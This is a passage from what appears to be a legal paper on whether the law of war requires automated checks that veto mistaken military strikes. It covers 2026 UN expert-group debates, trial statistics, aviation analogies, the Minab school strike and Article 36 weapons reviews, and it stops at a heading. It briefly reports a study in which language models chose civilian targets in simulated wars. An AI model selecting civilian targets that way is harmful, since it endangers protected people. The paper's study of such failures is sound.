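Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons for more than a decade, since 2017 mainly in a group of governmental experts. Their statements there are some of the best evidence of what they think the law requires, though they concern autonomous weapons, not machine checks on attacks that people have planned.

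The clearest disagreement came in the group's last session, held from 31 August to 4 September 2026 and recorded in an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Delegates were discussing a list of measures for keeping autonomous weapons under control. The ICRC said that all of the measures were required, even if the details varied, and that they reflected what armed forces already do with any weapon. Canada replied that the right measures depend on the context, and that it did not regard them as existing or cumulative obligations. Since even this general list is disputed, no one can plausibly claim that states have accepted a duty to install a particular kind of safeguard.

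Britain argued that Article 57 requires judgements about the expected effects of an attack, and that armed forces give effect to those judgements through "measures of control", only some of which involve direct human control. A machine veto could be one of these measures. Israel similarly said that people can exercise judgement through a system's design, its operating limits and the planning of the mission, without supervising it continuously. Both positions make it easier to argue that the law permits a veto, but neither implies that the law requires one.

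Singapore objected to wording that would have required people to keep the ability to act on their judgement throughout a weapon's operation. It gave the example of air defence, where a missile may arrive within seconds and nobody has time to intervene. This is a fair objection to continuous human control, but it also supports an automated check, because a machine may be the only way to stop a mistaken shot at an airliner when a person cannot act in time.

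Shortly before the group adopted its report, Türkiye said that its agreement should not be taken as acknowledging that the text reflected settled customary law, according to the United Nations transcript. It added that words like "must" should be read as referring only to each state's existing obligations. Statements like this make it difficult to argue later that a state accepted a rule merely by joining the consensus.

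### Abort, deactivate or self-destruct

The *Rolling text*, a December 2025 draft by the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS), contained one clause close to a veto. Under it, states should ensure that an autonomous weapon can be deactivated in time "and/or" has a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.

This falls well short of a duty to use a machine veto. The word "should" made it a recommendation, whereas the draft used "must" and "prohibited" elsewhere. Because of the "and/or", a state could satisfy it with an off switch that a person has to press. A timer that destroyed the weapon after an hour would also satisfy it, even if the weapon could not tell a clinic from an arms store. The draft did not require a weapon to abort when it detected a protected object. It did say that states may use these weapons only in accordance with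 the rules on precautions, but Article 57 already requires that.

Another clause told states to ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention. The more natural reading allows a missile to abort on its own if people set the condition for aborting before launch, because that condition is then one of the parameters. A broader reading might rule this out, since an abort changes the mission. Türkiye took a similarly permissive view of the later text, saying that the corresponding paragraph allowed autonomous functions within limits that a human had already authorised.

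States have written firmer rules when they wanted an automatic safeguard. The Hague Convention of 1907 on submarine mines forbids torpedoes that do not become harmless after missing their target. The amended mines protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons requires anti-personnel mines scattered from aircraft or artillery to destroy themselves, with no more than 10% failing to do so within 30 days. A backup must ensure that no more than one in a thousand still works after 120 days. The comparison is imperfect because these devices only have to wait, whereas a veto has to recognise something. Still, the protocol shows what a legal duty to install a safeguard looks like, since it specifies the weapon, the mechanism and the failure rate that states will tolerate.

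The group adopted a revised text by consensus on 4 September 2026. The text describes an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components that is capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target without intervention by its operator. A pure veto does not meet this description on its own, because it can't select or engage anything. But the international lawyer Aurel Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the new wording may also cover components that merely operate together with a weapon in a network. A veto connected to an autonomous missile might therefore count as part of the weapon. The strike on the clinic, which people planned and approved for an ordinary aircraft, would fall outside the text.

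American and Russian diplomats had much of the draft's protective language removed on the last day, according to the Washington Post report summarised in International Business Times UK's *US and Russia Quietly Strip Ethics and Human Review Safeguards* (2026). The cuts included requirements that systems behave predictably and reliably, that users consider ethics, and that people review AI-selected targets before a strike. Tan adds that each country brought roughly ten lawyers to a closed meeting, where smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes.

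Neither account lists the deactivation clause among the cuts, which is weak evidence that it survived. The loss of the clause on human review matters more to people who want humans to remain in charge of compliance than to advocates of a veto. That loss arguably makes a veto more useful, because when nobody reviews a target, an automated check may be the last chance to notice the ambulances.

### The review conference of November 2026

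The expert group's text went to the Convention's Seventh Review Conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons, but the proposal failed. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, and that activists blamed military powers such as Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language.

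The mandate lets the expert group work on an instrument during 2027 and 2028 but leaves open whether it will be binding, according to the legal news service Jurist. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law covers these weapons. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

Even with 98 states behind it, the call for a new treaty may not be the beginning of a customary rule, because a state that asks for a treaty is often conceding that existing law doesn't yet contain what it wants, or at least isn't clear enough. The 98 states were also asking for rules on autonomous weapons in general, which is little evidence of whether they would accept a block on attacks ordered by their own officers.

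The United States and Russia resist new rules largely on the ground that existing law is sufficient, and that law includes the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target. The more heavily they rely on existing law, the harder it is for them to explain why that law did not require an available check that would have caught a mistake. This argument doesn't oblige either government to use a veto, but critics could reasonably raise it after a strike like the one on the clinic.

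The 128 parties to the Convention decide by consensus, so any of them could keep a duty to abort out of the instrument. Supporters could instead negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as others did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States and Russia joined neither treaty, and a treaty on vetoes would likewise bind only the states that joined it.

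## How much proof of reliability the duty would demand

No treaty or tribunal has named an automated check as a required precaution, so the case for a duty still rests on Article 57 and on the claim that the check reduces civilian harm. Anyone who says a veto has been shown to reduce harm has to explain what it was compared with, how the harm was measured and in what setting.

### The same force with and without the veto

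The useful comparison is between a force with the veto and the same force without it. A veto that misses one clinic in four shouldn't be judged against a perfect one, because Article 57 requires feasible precautions and the human checks that forces already use miss clinics too. Comparing the program with an analyst isn't much better, because most forces would keep the analyst and add the program. The two together should catch more clinics than the analyst alone, unless the analyst stops checking.

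*Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, an essay on military ethics, argues that no weapon is reliable in general, only for a particular task, in particular conditions and in the hands of particular people. One example is the anti-radiation missile, which homes in on the strongest radio source. The missile behaves very predictably, so it will predictably hit a civilian transmitter if somebody fires it where civilian and military ones are mixed. A veto could fail in much the same way if a program that recognises every red crescent were used in a district where the clinics don't display one.

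Whether a veto appears to reduce mistakes also depends on whether they are measured as a rate or a total. Suppose a veto cuts the share of strikes that hit civilians by mistake from 2% to 0.5%, and the force responds by carrying out four times as many strikes. The number of mistaken strikes stays the same, even though each strike is safer. Since Article 57 applies attack by attack, the error rate is probably the right measure for the legal argument. The total matters more to the people living under the strikes, and a force that reported only the rate would leave out something important.

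### An invented example

Suppose a force plans 1,000 strikes, of which 20 would mistakenly hit civilians. The veto blocks 15 of those 20 and wrongly blocks 49 of the other 980, or 5%. Five mistaken strikes go ahead instead of 20, but only 15 of the 64 blocks, or 23%, are right.

The veto has prevented three-quarters of the mistakes, but about three in four of these blocks are false, so an officer who deals with them may conclude that the veto is useless. A commander therefore learns little from a single figure for "accuracy".

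The example assumes that planners stay as careful as they were before. If they relax because they expect the software to catch their errors, they will make more of them. Even if the software still catches three in four, the benefit disappears once initial errors rise from 20 to 80, because the software would then miss 20, as many as planners made originally.

| Situation | Mistaken strikes planned | Caught | Carried out | Lawful strikes blocked | Share of blocks that are right |
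|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No veto | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 | – |
| Veto, planners as careful as before | 20 | 15 | 5 | 49 | 23% |
| Veto, planners' errors double | 40 | 30 | 10 | 48 | 38% |
| Veto, planners' errors quadruple | 80 | 60 | 20 | 46 | 57% |

The share of blocks that prove right, shown in the last column, rises as planners make more errors. A force that judged its veto by this figure would see it more than double, even though civilians were no safer than they had been without the veto. To notice the problem, the force would have to count the errors reaching the veto and have a record of how many there were before the veto was introduced.

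The table also assumes that officers respect every correct block. If they lifted one in three of the correct blocks in the second row, five more mistaken strikes would go ahead, bringing the total to 10. Officers who can override blocks are quite likely to do this, since an officer who lifts every block without looking will be right 77% of the time. A trial therefore has to count what the force finally struck.

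The veto's benefit depends on how often the force makes mistakes as well as on the software. If a very careful staff made two mistakes in 1,000 strikes, the same veto would catch one or two of them and still block about 50 lawful strikes. Wolf similarly argues that, for precautions in general, halving an error rate of two in ten does far more good than halving a rate of one in a hundred, and so justifies a much greater military disadvantage. Evidence that a veto helped a careless force may therefore not show that a careful force has a duty to use one.

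### How many strikes a trial would need

The simplest trial would assign strikes at random to be planned with or without the veto and then count the mistakes. Statisticians usually want a trial large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of the expected size, using a test that would report an effect only 5% of the time if there were none. For a fall from 2% to 0.5%, the number of strikes needed in each group is roughly

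(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.005 × 0.995) ÷ (0.02 − 0.005)² ≈ 860.

The force would expect about 17 mistakes in one group and four in the other. A large air campaign could supply 1,720 strikes, but a small war could not. The number of strikes needed rises quickly if mistakes are rarer. Showing a fall from 0.2% to 0.05%, which is the same proportional improvement, would take about 8,700 strikes in each group.

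These figures assume that the force finds out about every mistake. If it learned of only half of them, it would be comparing observed mistake rates of 1% and 0.25% and would need about 1,730 strikes in each group. Randomly assigning the veto by strike may also not work well, because planners who have it for some strikes may be less careful on the others. Assigning it by planning team would avoid this but require still more strikes.

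An easier method is to run the veto silently on strikes that people have planned without it, and record which ones it would have blocked. Each strike serves as its own comparison. The force can use old cases and deliberately include many known mistakes. But a small sample still leaves a lot of doubt. If a veto catches 15 of 20 past mistakes, the usual 95% confidence interval for its true catch rate runs from about 51% to 91%.

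Silent running can't show whether planners would become careless, because they never see the program's output. It is also indefensible during live operations if someone is watching that output. An officer who knows that the program has just flagged a clinic can't let the strike go ahead for the sake of the experiment, because paragraph 2(b) may already require that the strike be suspended.

Exercises can fill some of this gap. Trainers could give planning teams several hundred target files, plant errors in some of them, and compare teams that have the veto with teams that don't. Airports similarly insert pictures of weapons into baggage screeners' X-ray images to measure how many the screeners miss and to help keep them alert. A week-long exercise probably wouldn't reveal the habits that planners form over a year, so a force would have to repeat it.

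### What the existing evidence measures

No published trial seems to have compared a force's strikes with and without a machine veto. The existing evidence is about the causes of civilian harm, the accuracy of image recognition, or the dangers of letting AI propose targets.

Larry Lewis, an analyst at the American research organisation CNA, reviewed more than 2,000 incidents of civilian harm to see which causes AI might address. Two broad causes stand out: attackers mistake civilians for fighters, or they identify the target correctly but fail to notice civilians near it. AI could help with the first by recognising protected symbols, and with the second by alerting a crew to people who have arrived since the last estimate. This is the most relevant evidence for vetoes because it starts from real failures, and it suggests that many of them involved something a check could look for. But Lewis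 studied causes and did not test a tool, so his review can't show how often a program would have raised the alarm in time, or how many lawful strikes it would have blocked.

Devitt (2022) cites Lewis's work to support the view that human-AI teams, "done well", could make it easier to comply with the law. She warns that if engineers spend most of their time labelling military targets and very little labelling protected objects, the system will be poor at recognising those objects. A veto has some advantage here because schools and hospitals are ordinary things, and Devitt notes that there are far more training images of ordinary things than of military equipment.

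She also describes a medical program trained on covid-19 scans. Some patients had been scanned lying down, and they were more likely to be seriously ill, so the program learned to predict serious illness from the patient's position. A veto trained on pictures of clinics with ambulances outside could similarly learn to recognise ambulances rather than clinics. It would do well on a test set drawn from the same pictures but miss a clinic whose ambulances were away.

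Figures on recognition in the field are scarce. According to Air Force Times, data published in 2024 showed that the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main targeting platform, identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad conditions. These figures cover the recognition of targets, not of things to spare, and current systems are probably much better. Still, the drop in bad conditions is a reason not to rely on average accuracy.

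A program that is less accurate than the analysts can still be worth adding. If Maven and the analysts had made their mistakes independently, they would both have been wrong about the same object only about 6% of the time (0.40 × 0.16). But their mistakes surely overlap, since snow or haze leads both to make errors, so the gain would be smaller. Only testing them together would show how much smaller.

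Most tests of legal compliance have had language models choose targets. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) put three general-purpose models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1, through 90 simulated crises in three regions. All three chose some civilian targets, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. LLaMA averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90. The models also tolerated more harm as a crisis went on, with the average score for expected civilian casualties rising from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

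The study didn't test whether these models could check someone else's targets, so its results don't show how well they would work as vetoes. A model that proposes a strike on a power station in a simulated war might still recognise a hospital in a photograph. The models are also more than a year old, which is a long time in this field. The study's design is more useful to a tester than its scores. The study shows that two models in the same role can differ almost fourfold, so a force that replaces the model inside its veto has to test again. It also shows that behaviour can change over a long simulation, which a test of single images would miss.

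Wolf examines systems that propose targets and how errors can enter at each stage. A lawyer may wrongly classify a whole group of people as fighters, engineers may choose misleading signs of membership, the software may misread the data, or the force may find the wrong person at the right address. Wolf calls the share of these errors that a human reviewer then catches the "detection rate". His percentages are illustrative rather than measured, but the scheme is useful here because a veto is another reviewer at the end of the process. He also distinguishes a reviewer who looks again at the data the system has already used from one who applies a new test. The second is more promising for a veto too, because a program that rereads the same file will probably repeat any mistake in it.

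The same system can have different error rates depending on how strictly its users set it. In one of Wolf's examples, people who match every sign of membership are real targets 99% of the time, but half of the real targets don't match every sign. Loosening the requirement finds more of them but also includes more civilians. A veto has a similar setting. If it blocks on weaker evidence, it stops more strikes on clinics but also more lawful strikes. Test results therefore apply only to the setting tested. If officers complain about false blocks and a technician raises the threshold, the tested rate of stopping strikes on clinics no longer holds.

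Reports from the field, such as those from Gaza that Perry World House cites, are more alarming but harder to interpret. In the 2026 war with Iran, critics blamed over-reliance on AI for errors and civilian deaths, while the White House insisted that all the targets were legitimate, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Lawfare argues that AI can create new sources of error and can magnify old ones by letting one operator engage more targets. All of this concerns software that helps to start attacks, and none of it compares the same force with and without the software, so the size of the effect is unknown. These accounts still make the carelessness in the invented example more plausible, because people who trust a machine's suggestions may also trust it when it doesn't veto an attack.

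### Collision avoidance and the 737 MAX

Aviation has more experience than the armed forces' targeting staffs with machines that overrule people, and it offers one clear success and one disaster.

The success is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the US Air Force began fitting to F-16 fighters in 2014. The system continually predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot hasn't reacted, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. The pilot can override it. In 2016 it rescued a student pilot over Arizona who had lost consciousness in a hard turn. The Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots.

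No randomised trial was needed to show that automatic ground-collision avoidance saves pilots. When a pilot is unconscious and the aircraft pulls itself out of a dive, the flight recorder data show that it would otherwise have crashed. A veto rarely provides such proof. After it blocks a strike, someone still has to find out whether the building was a clinic, and the people inside may have left by then. A veto also has to identify things that can move or be disguised, whereas terrain is fixed and mapped.

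The designers gave the system three goals, in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Preventing crashes came third because pilots would have switched off a system that interfered with ordinary low flying. The system therefore waits until an alert pilot would already have pulled up, so pilots have little opportunity to rely on it instead of looking out of the window. A targeting veto could likewise run only after the planners have finished and signed their own verification. They would still know the check was coming, but they couldn't use its answer in place of their own work.

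The Boeing 737 MAX had an automatic nose-down system, MCAS, that relied on one sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings triggered it repeatedly, the crews failed to regain control, and the two crashes killed 346 people. The pilots' manuals had not described the system before the first crash.

MCAS moved the aircraft's controls, whereas a pure veto can only withhold an attack, so the closest comparison is a veto that wrongly blocks an attack and that the crew can't override. In 2019 the US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing, in assessing the system's safety, had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond correctly, but had not tested how they would react when a single fault set off several alarms at once. A force would make the same mistake if it tested its veto only on rested officers with one screen.

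The Boeing 737 MAX carried passengers for about 17 months before its first crash. That record was little evidence of safety, because the dangerous fault was rare. Boeing redesigned the flight-control system involved, MCAS, to compare two sensors, act only once each time the condition arose, and never push the nose down harder than the pilots could counter by pulling back. The sensor comparison is the most important change for a veto, which should not depend on a single source of data.

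### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a missile strike destroyed much of a primary school in the southern city of Minab. AP (2026) concluded that at least one American missile had hit the school and that more than 100 children had died. Egypt Independent reported that Iranian state media put the death toll at 168 children and 14 adults.

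The US government has not published the findings of its official investigation into the school strike. When a group of senators asked for the results in July, Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026) reported that an initial military inquiry had found American forces probably responsible. Egypt Independent reports that investigators had submitted findings in April to US Central Command, which ran the campaign. In October the Pentagon planned to withhold its report until after the November elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026), and it does not seem to have released the report since. The account below therefore depends on leaks, though they mostly agree.

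The school building had once been part of a naval base belonging to Iran's Revolutionary Guards. A wall had separated the two since some time between 2013 and 2016. Human Rights Watch (2026), citing the New York Times, says that Central Command officers took the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. Just Security adds that the officers reportedly did not check the data against current images or intelligence.

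The correct information was available. Commercial satellite pictures from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch, according to CCTV's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), which summarises an American news report. An intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database. The school also had its own website.

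Investigators told the American outlet that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on the AI system Maven, while the sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people. The two accounts are compatible. Semafor explains that reviewers with old information had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared current satellite pictures with earlier ones, and nobody seems to have done that.

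If stale data was the cause, comparing the strike order with the intelligence agency's database would not have triggered a veto, because the two would have matched. A program would instead have had to check recent pictures, public maps or the analyst's note. The Decoder suggests an automatic comparison with public maps, which is technically easy and would probably have been enough if the maps marked the school.

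An even simpler check would have blocked any target whose file relied on pictures older than, say, a year. It would need only a reliable date for each piece of evidence, not image recognition. It would also block many targets that had not changed, because naval bases rarely move, and staff would have to order new pictures for each one. That extra work seems small for strikes planned before the war began. But the check could miss an outdated target if somebody updated the file without looking at the building, because the record would then have a recent date.

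People would also have had to deal with the veto's warnings. The Decoder reports that Maven suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. At the error rates in the invented example, a veto would have blocked about 64 of them, and at an hour each, those would have taken about 64 hours of analysts' time. A few analysts could do that in two or three days before a planned campaign, but one analyst could not do it during the first night. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* says analysts had been unable to update all the information before the strikes began. A check might have helped by showing them which files to update first.

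The most worrying detail is that some staff thought they already had such a check. According to CCTV, they expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information in the basic intelligence on a target. A spokesperson for Palantir, which makes Maven, said that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in intelligence. If the report is right, expecting a check made the planners more careless, as a real veto can, so in the terms of the table their errors rose while the software caught none of them.

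Minab is good evidence that the failure a veto is meant to prevent does happen, with terrible results, but it isn't evidence that a particular veto works. Now that the mistake is known, anyone can design a program that would have caught it, so testers should give a program little credit for doing so. A fair test would check whether the program catches other mistakes that its designers did not know about.

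### Whether war allows a fair test

Sceptics can argue that no test will ever support a legal duty, because the facts testers need are too hard to get in war. An attacker often doesn't learn who was in a building it destroyed, and it learns even less about one it spared, unless it keeps a drone overhead. If staff record every blocked target as "probably civilian", the veto will always seem right.

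Battlefields also change. Perry World House considers it almost impossible to assemble data that capture every aspect of a military environment, and Human Rights Watch warns that data from one conflict may be unsuitable for testing a system meant for another. A veto trained on hospitals in one country may not recognise a field clinic in a school basement in another. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* points out that a sandstorm can also make a dependable system useless within an hour.

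Deception is a harder problem than sandstorms because the enemy will respond to the veto. Once a rocket crew learns that a red crescent stops American bombs, it will paint red crescents on more arms stores. The false-block rate will then exceed the one the force measured before the war, and it will keep rising for as long as the trick works. Test results for a veto can therefore become outdated in a way that those for an aircraft's altimeter don't. This is a good reason to keep testing and to let officers lift a block, but a weaker reason to do without the veto, since false crescents don't make it more likely to miss a real clinic.

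Advocates can reply that a force doesn't need to prove everything at once. It could start by testing the veto on the files of past mistakes and a much larger number of correct strikes, and then run exercises with planted errors. If the results were good, it could show the veto's warnings to planners as advisory alerts, only for planned strikes and only for fixed sites such as schools and hospitals. The force would send a drone back to a random sample of both flagged and passed targets, because checking only the flagged ones wouldn't reveal what the veto had missed. It would introduce an overridable block later, and go back a stage if false blocks or the planners' own errors rose above a limit set in advance.

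Human Rights Watch objects to testing AI on the battlefield, arguing that developers must establish how a system behaves before a force uses it against real people, and that withdrawing a bad system afterwards is not a sufficient safeguard. The objection is convincing for software that proposes targets, because an error can kill someone who would otherwise have lived. It has less force against an advisory alert, because a wrong or missing alert leaves the planners where they would have been without it, provided that they have done their own work. Minab casts doubt on that condition, so the force should measure the planners' error rate as well as the program's from the first day.

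Staged use is also limited because results from planned strikes on fixed sites don't carry over to a patrol under fire, where the pictures are worse and there is no time for a second look. A force might have excellent evidence for the easy cases and almost none for the hard ones. The duty, if there is one, would then cover only the easy cases.

### Who has to prove it

Before a tribunal, the side alleging a breach normally has to prove it, and the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission required clear and convincing evidence. A government whose citizens died in the clinic would have to show that the check was feasible and probably that it would have changed the outcome. It could hardly prove this alone, because the attacker holds the software, the logs and the test results.

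Requiring the claimant to prove everything would therefore reward a force for never testing its veto. It would be fairer, and consistent with the Commission's approach to missing evidence, to require the claimant to give some reason to think that the check works, such as published tests, another army's experience or the attacker's own manual. The attacker would then have to explain why it did not use the check, and pointing to a lack of proof would not be enough. No tribunal has yet applied this reasoning to software.

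Wolf's analysis gives it some support. He argues that a force using a system that classifies targets must first find out how often it is wrong, because without that number no one can judge whether further precautions are feasible. The same seems true of a veto that a force already owns. This doesn't create a duty to buy or invent one, but a force that already has the program, and has files from past strikes to test it on, would struggle to call a few weeks of testing impracticable. Its weapons review may already have produced some of the data.

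The amount of proof should depend on what the veto is allowed to do. Article 57 sets no statistical threshold, such as the 5% test. Militaries ask a second analyst to look at a target or put a fence round a minefield without first running a randomised trial, because these measures take little effort and there is an obvious reason to expect them to help. An advisory alert that takes a few minutes before a planned strike is similar, so decent results from past cases and exercises should be enough to require planners to read it. It would be unreasonable to require a trial with 860 strikes in each group first.

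An overridable block needs better evidence, chiefly on how many lawful strikes it delays and whether officers override the right blocks. Here, the people who want to install it should have to show that the delays are tolerable. A hard block needs the most evidence, because nobody can correct its mistakes during the attack. Its supporters would need to show that it works better than an overridable block, provide results from the conditions where the force means to use it, and show that false blocks will rarely leave troops or a threatened town exposed.

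A commander can't do these calculations on the night, so the armed force has to run the tests and tell its officers what the veto can recognise, in what conditions, and how often it has been wrong. With the figures from the invented example, the commander in the clinic case would then know that a warning meant roughly a one-in-four chance that the building was protected.

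## Whether a veto needs a weapons review, and what a review can settle

Article 36 requires states that have ratified the Protocol to carry out a legal review of new weapons. The review usually takes place long before any attack, and reviewers should already be examining how a weapon performs and what its users need to know. If a veto has to pass such a review, the findings could settle some of what Article 57 leaves vague. The review could also delay the veto and give a force an excuse for not using it.

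### How a review works

Article 36, which the ICRC reproduces in its online casebook, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a "new weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether its use "would, in some or all circumstances, be prohibited" by the Protocol or by any other international rule that binds that state. Buchan (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* that this is one of the few rules of the law of war that apply in peacetime.

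The article does not prescribe a procedure. *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (Lawand, 2006), written for the ICRC, describes the procedures some states have set up. Belgium, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden assigned reviews to committees, which may include doctors and engineers as well as lawyers. In Australia and the United States, a senior military lawyer is responsible and consults specialists. Reviewers should start while the weapon is still a design, review it again as prototypes appear, and finish before the government signs a production contract. A government buying a finished weapon has to review it before the purchase, and can't rely on the manufacturer's opinion or another state's.

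Reviewers first look for a rule on that type of weapon, such as the bans on poison and blinding lasers. If there isn't one, they apply general rules, such as the prohibition on weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military objective. They consider the weapon's normal or expected use, not every possible misuse. The evidence includes the accuracy and reliability of the targeting mechanism. Lawand thinks reviewers should have the power to order tests.

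Reviewers can approve a weapon, reject it, or approve it with restrictions that go into the rules of engagement. They can also withhold approval until engineers change the design. Under Sweden's rules, for example, reviewers must press for "construction changes", a different project or limits on use if a weapon doesn't meet the law's requirements. The power to require a design change matters most for vetoes, because fitting a veto is a construction change.

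AI makes weapons reviews harder. Besides unrepresentative training data and deception, Buchan points out that a neural network may pass its tests for reasons its engineers can't explain, and may keep changing after approval. He thinks the technical experts should have to satisfy the reviewers on these points. If they can't, the reviewers may have to confine the system to predictable surroundings or require direct human control.

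### Which states must conduct reviews

Every state that has ratified the Protocol has this duty, according to the ICRC's *Legal Review of New Weapons*, and some other states have adopted similar procedures. Few seem to comply. Lawand knew of six states that had shown the ICRC their procedures, and of two more, Britain and France, that said they conducted reviews. In The Strategist's *Keeping up with conflict* (2019), Buchan puts the number of states known to conduct reviews at fewer than 20, out of more than 170 parties. That number may have grown since, and because states tend to keep their reviews secret, some may conduct them without outsiders knowing. But even if the true number were three times as high, most parties would be in breach.

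It is doubtful that Article 36 is also customary law. When nearly all states have accepted a rule by treaty, their conduct may show only that they are following the treaty, a problem lawyers call the Baxter paradox. Courts sometimes treat very wide ratification as evidence of custom, but the parties' poor record of compliance weakens that argument here. The practice of non-parties adds little evidence. Buchan finds only two that are known to conduct reviews, the United States and Israel. The United States does so as a matter of policy and has said that it does not regard Article 36 as customary. Israel praises reviews as the best way to ensure that its weapons are lawful, but does not call them a customary duty.

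Buchan finds a firmer basis in Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, which obliges states to respect the law of war and ensure respect for it. This duty is customary, and he reasons that a state cannot meet it without checking weapons before sending them into battle. The resulting duty to review weapons is narrower than the one in Article 36, because it covers only the law of war and begins later than when a state first studies a weapon. It still covers most of the law relevant to vetoes, because the rules on precautions are part of the law of war.

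### A missile, a bomb release and a planner's screen

The clearest case for review is a veto built into a missile. Galliott and Scholz accept that their design would require a review, because an existing weapon counts as new if a modification alters its function. The Netherlands and Switzerland similarly say that reviewers assessing a missile must consider a targeting sensor installed in it. A review also has practical value, because a missile that aborts still has to come down somewhere. If it destroys itself above houses, the debris may kill people whom the unmodified missile would have missed.

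A block in the firing chain probably needs a review too. Buchan treats sensors and software as part of a weapon system if they are an "integral element" of the weapon, meaning critical to enabling an attack. A program that must unlock the bomb release before the crew can drop a bomb seems to meet that test. Some American definitions are narrower. Lawand quotes one, proposed by a Pentagon working group, that limits weapon systems to components with a "direct injury or damaging effect". A lock injures nobody, but it changes how an existing weapon works, and the US Air Force reviews modified weapons, so a cautious lawyer would review it anyway.

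The hardest case is an advisory alert in planning software, which isn't a weapon and so falls under Article 36 only if it is a "means" or "method" of warfare. Buchan adopts a definition of "means" as equipment that is not a weapon but has "a direct impact on the offensive capability" of a force. He therefore includes systems that process information for targeting, but not software that only maps terrain. He counts Israel's Lavender as a means, along with Gospel, which proposes buildings as targets, even though people make the final decisions. A program that compares drone footage with a target file also processes information for targeting.

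In *Combat Code Compliance*, a doctoral thesis on the development of AI for targeting, Afina (2024) reads the term more narrowly. She relies on an ICRC definition that refers to the physical means of inflicting damage, and concludes that software that is not a weapon falls outside Article 36. Her point that software is intangible is not very persuasive, since the code inside a missile is equally intangible and some states treat hostile computer code as a weapon. A more persuasive argument is that analysing pictures is a different activity from inflicting damage.

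Buchan's examples all help a force to find targets, whereas a veto can only remove them. One could therefore argue that a veto, like the safety catch on a rifle, isn't a means of warfare and falls outside Article 36. The article exists to keep unlawful weapons off the battlefield, and a warning about a clinic can't make a lawful attack unlawful.

However, Buchan's definition requires only an impact on offensive capability, which need not be an increase. A veto that blocks one strike in 16, as in the invented example, has such an impact. Planners may also take the absence of a warning as clearance to attack. The program would then influence them much as one that labels a building a lawful target does, which is a good reason to review it, whatever its designers intended.

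A standing order to run every planned strike through the check might also be a "method" of warfare. Lawand includes operating procedures in the review, while Buchan limits methods to the "structural" use of a weapon or means, as distinct from particular tactics. The order is probably structural because it covers all planned strikes, unlike one officer's decision to run the check on one building.

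Afina would require lawyers to review planning software whatever its label. She bases this on Article 57 itself, reasoning that people who plan attacks assume their software is reliable, and that somebody must have examined it before they can do so. She also relies on the duty to ensure respect for the law of war. The label matters more for the United States, which by Buchan's account reviews weapons and weapon systems but not means and methods in general. An alert could therefore reach an American planner's laptop without a weapons review, although the same code in a missile would need one.

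An alert considered alone should pass review easily, since hardly any rule forbids warning an officer about a clinic. Privacy may be a difficulty, because reviewers must apply human rights law as well as the law of war, and Buchan says mass surveillance may interfere with civilians' right to privacy. A check that needed constant footage of a whole city could raise that problem.

### Why approval doesn't settle whether an attack is lawful

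The Council of Delegates (2024), which brings together the organisations of the Red Cross and Red Crescent, recalled in a resolution that any new weapon "must be capable of being used and must only be used" in compliance with the law. A weapons review deals mainly with whether a weapon can be used lawfully, while Article 57 concerns its use in each attack.

An ordinary laser-guided bomb without a veto would pass a review, because crews can direct it at a military objective and use it lawfully in many places. That approval does not cover the decision to drop it on a particular building. If the planners in the clinic case ignored that morning's footage and a working check without good reason, they would breach Article 57 even though the bomb was approved. They could also breach it with a missile that had an excellent veto, by attacking an arms store while the street outside was crowded when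 they could easily have waited until night.

Lawand lists general rules of the Protocol for reviewers to apply, including proportionality but not Article 57, on precautions. She doesn't present the list as complete, and Article 36 refers to the whole Protocol, so the omission doesn't make precautions irrelevant. It may reflect how hard it is to judge feasibility before anyone knows the target, the time available or the danger to troops.

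Buchan does include precautions in weapons reviews, though he thinks the commander is often the best judge of what is feasible. He wants reviewers to consider whether a weapon makes precautions harder, and to attach conditions if it does. His example is Where's Daddy?, an Israeli system that tracks suspected fighters to their homes. Because the system leads to attacks on places where families live, he argues that reviewers must require a careful estimate of civilian harm before each attack and stress the need to consider precautions such as waiting or using a less destructive weapon.

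### Whether reviewers could demand a veto

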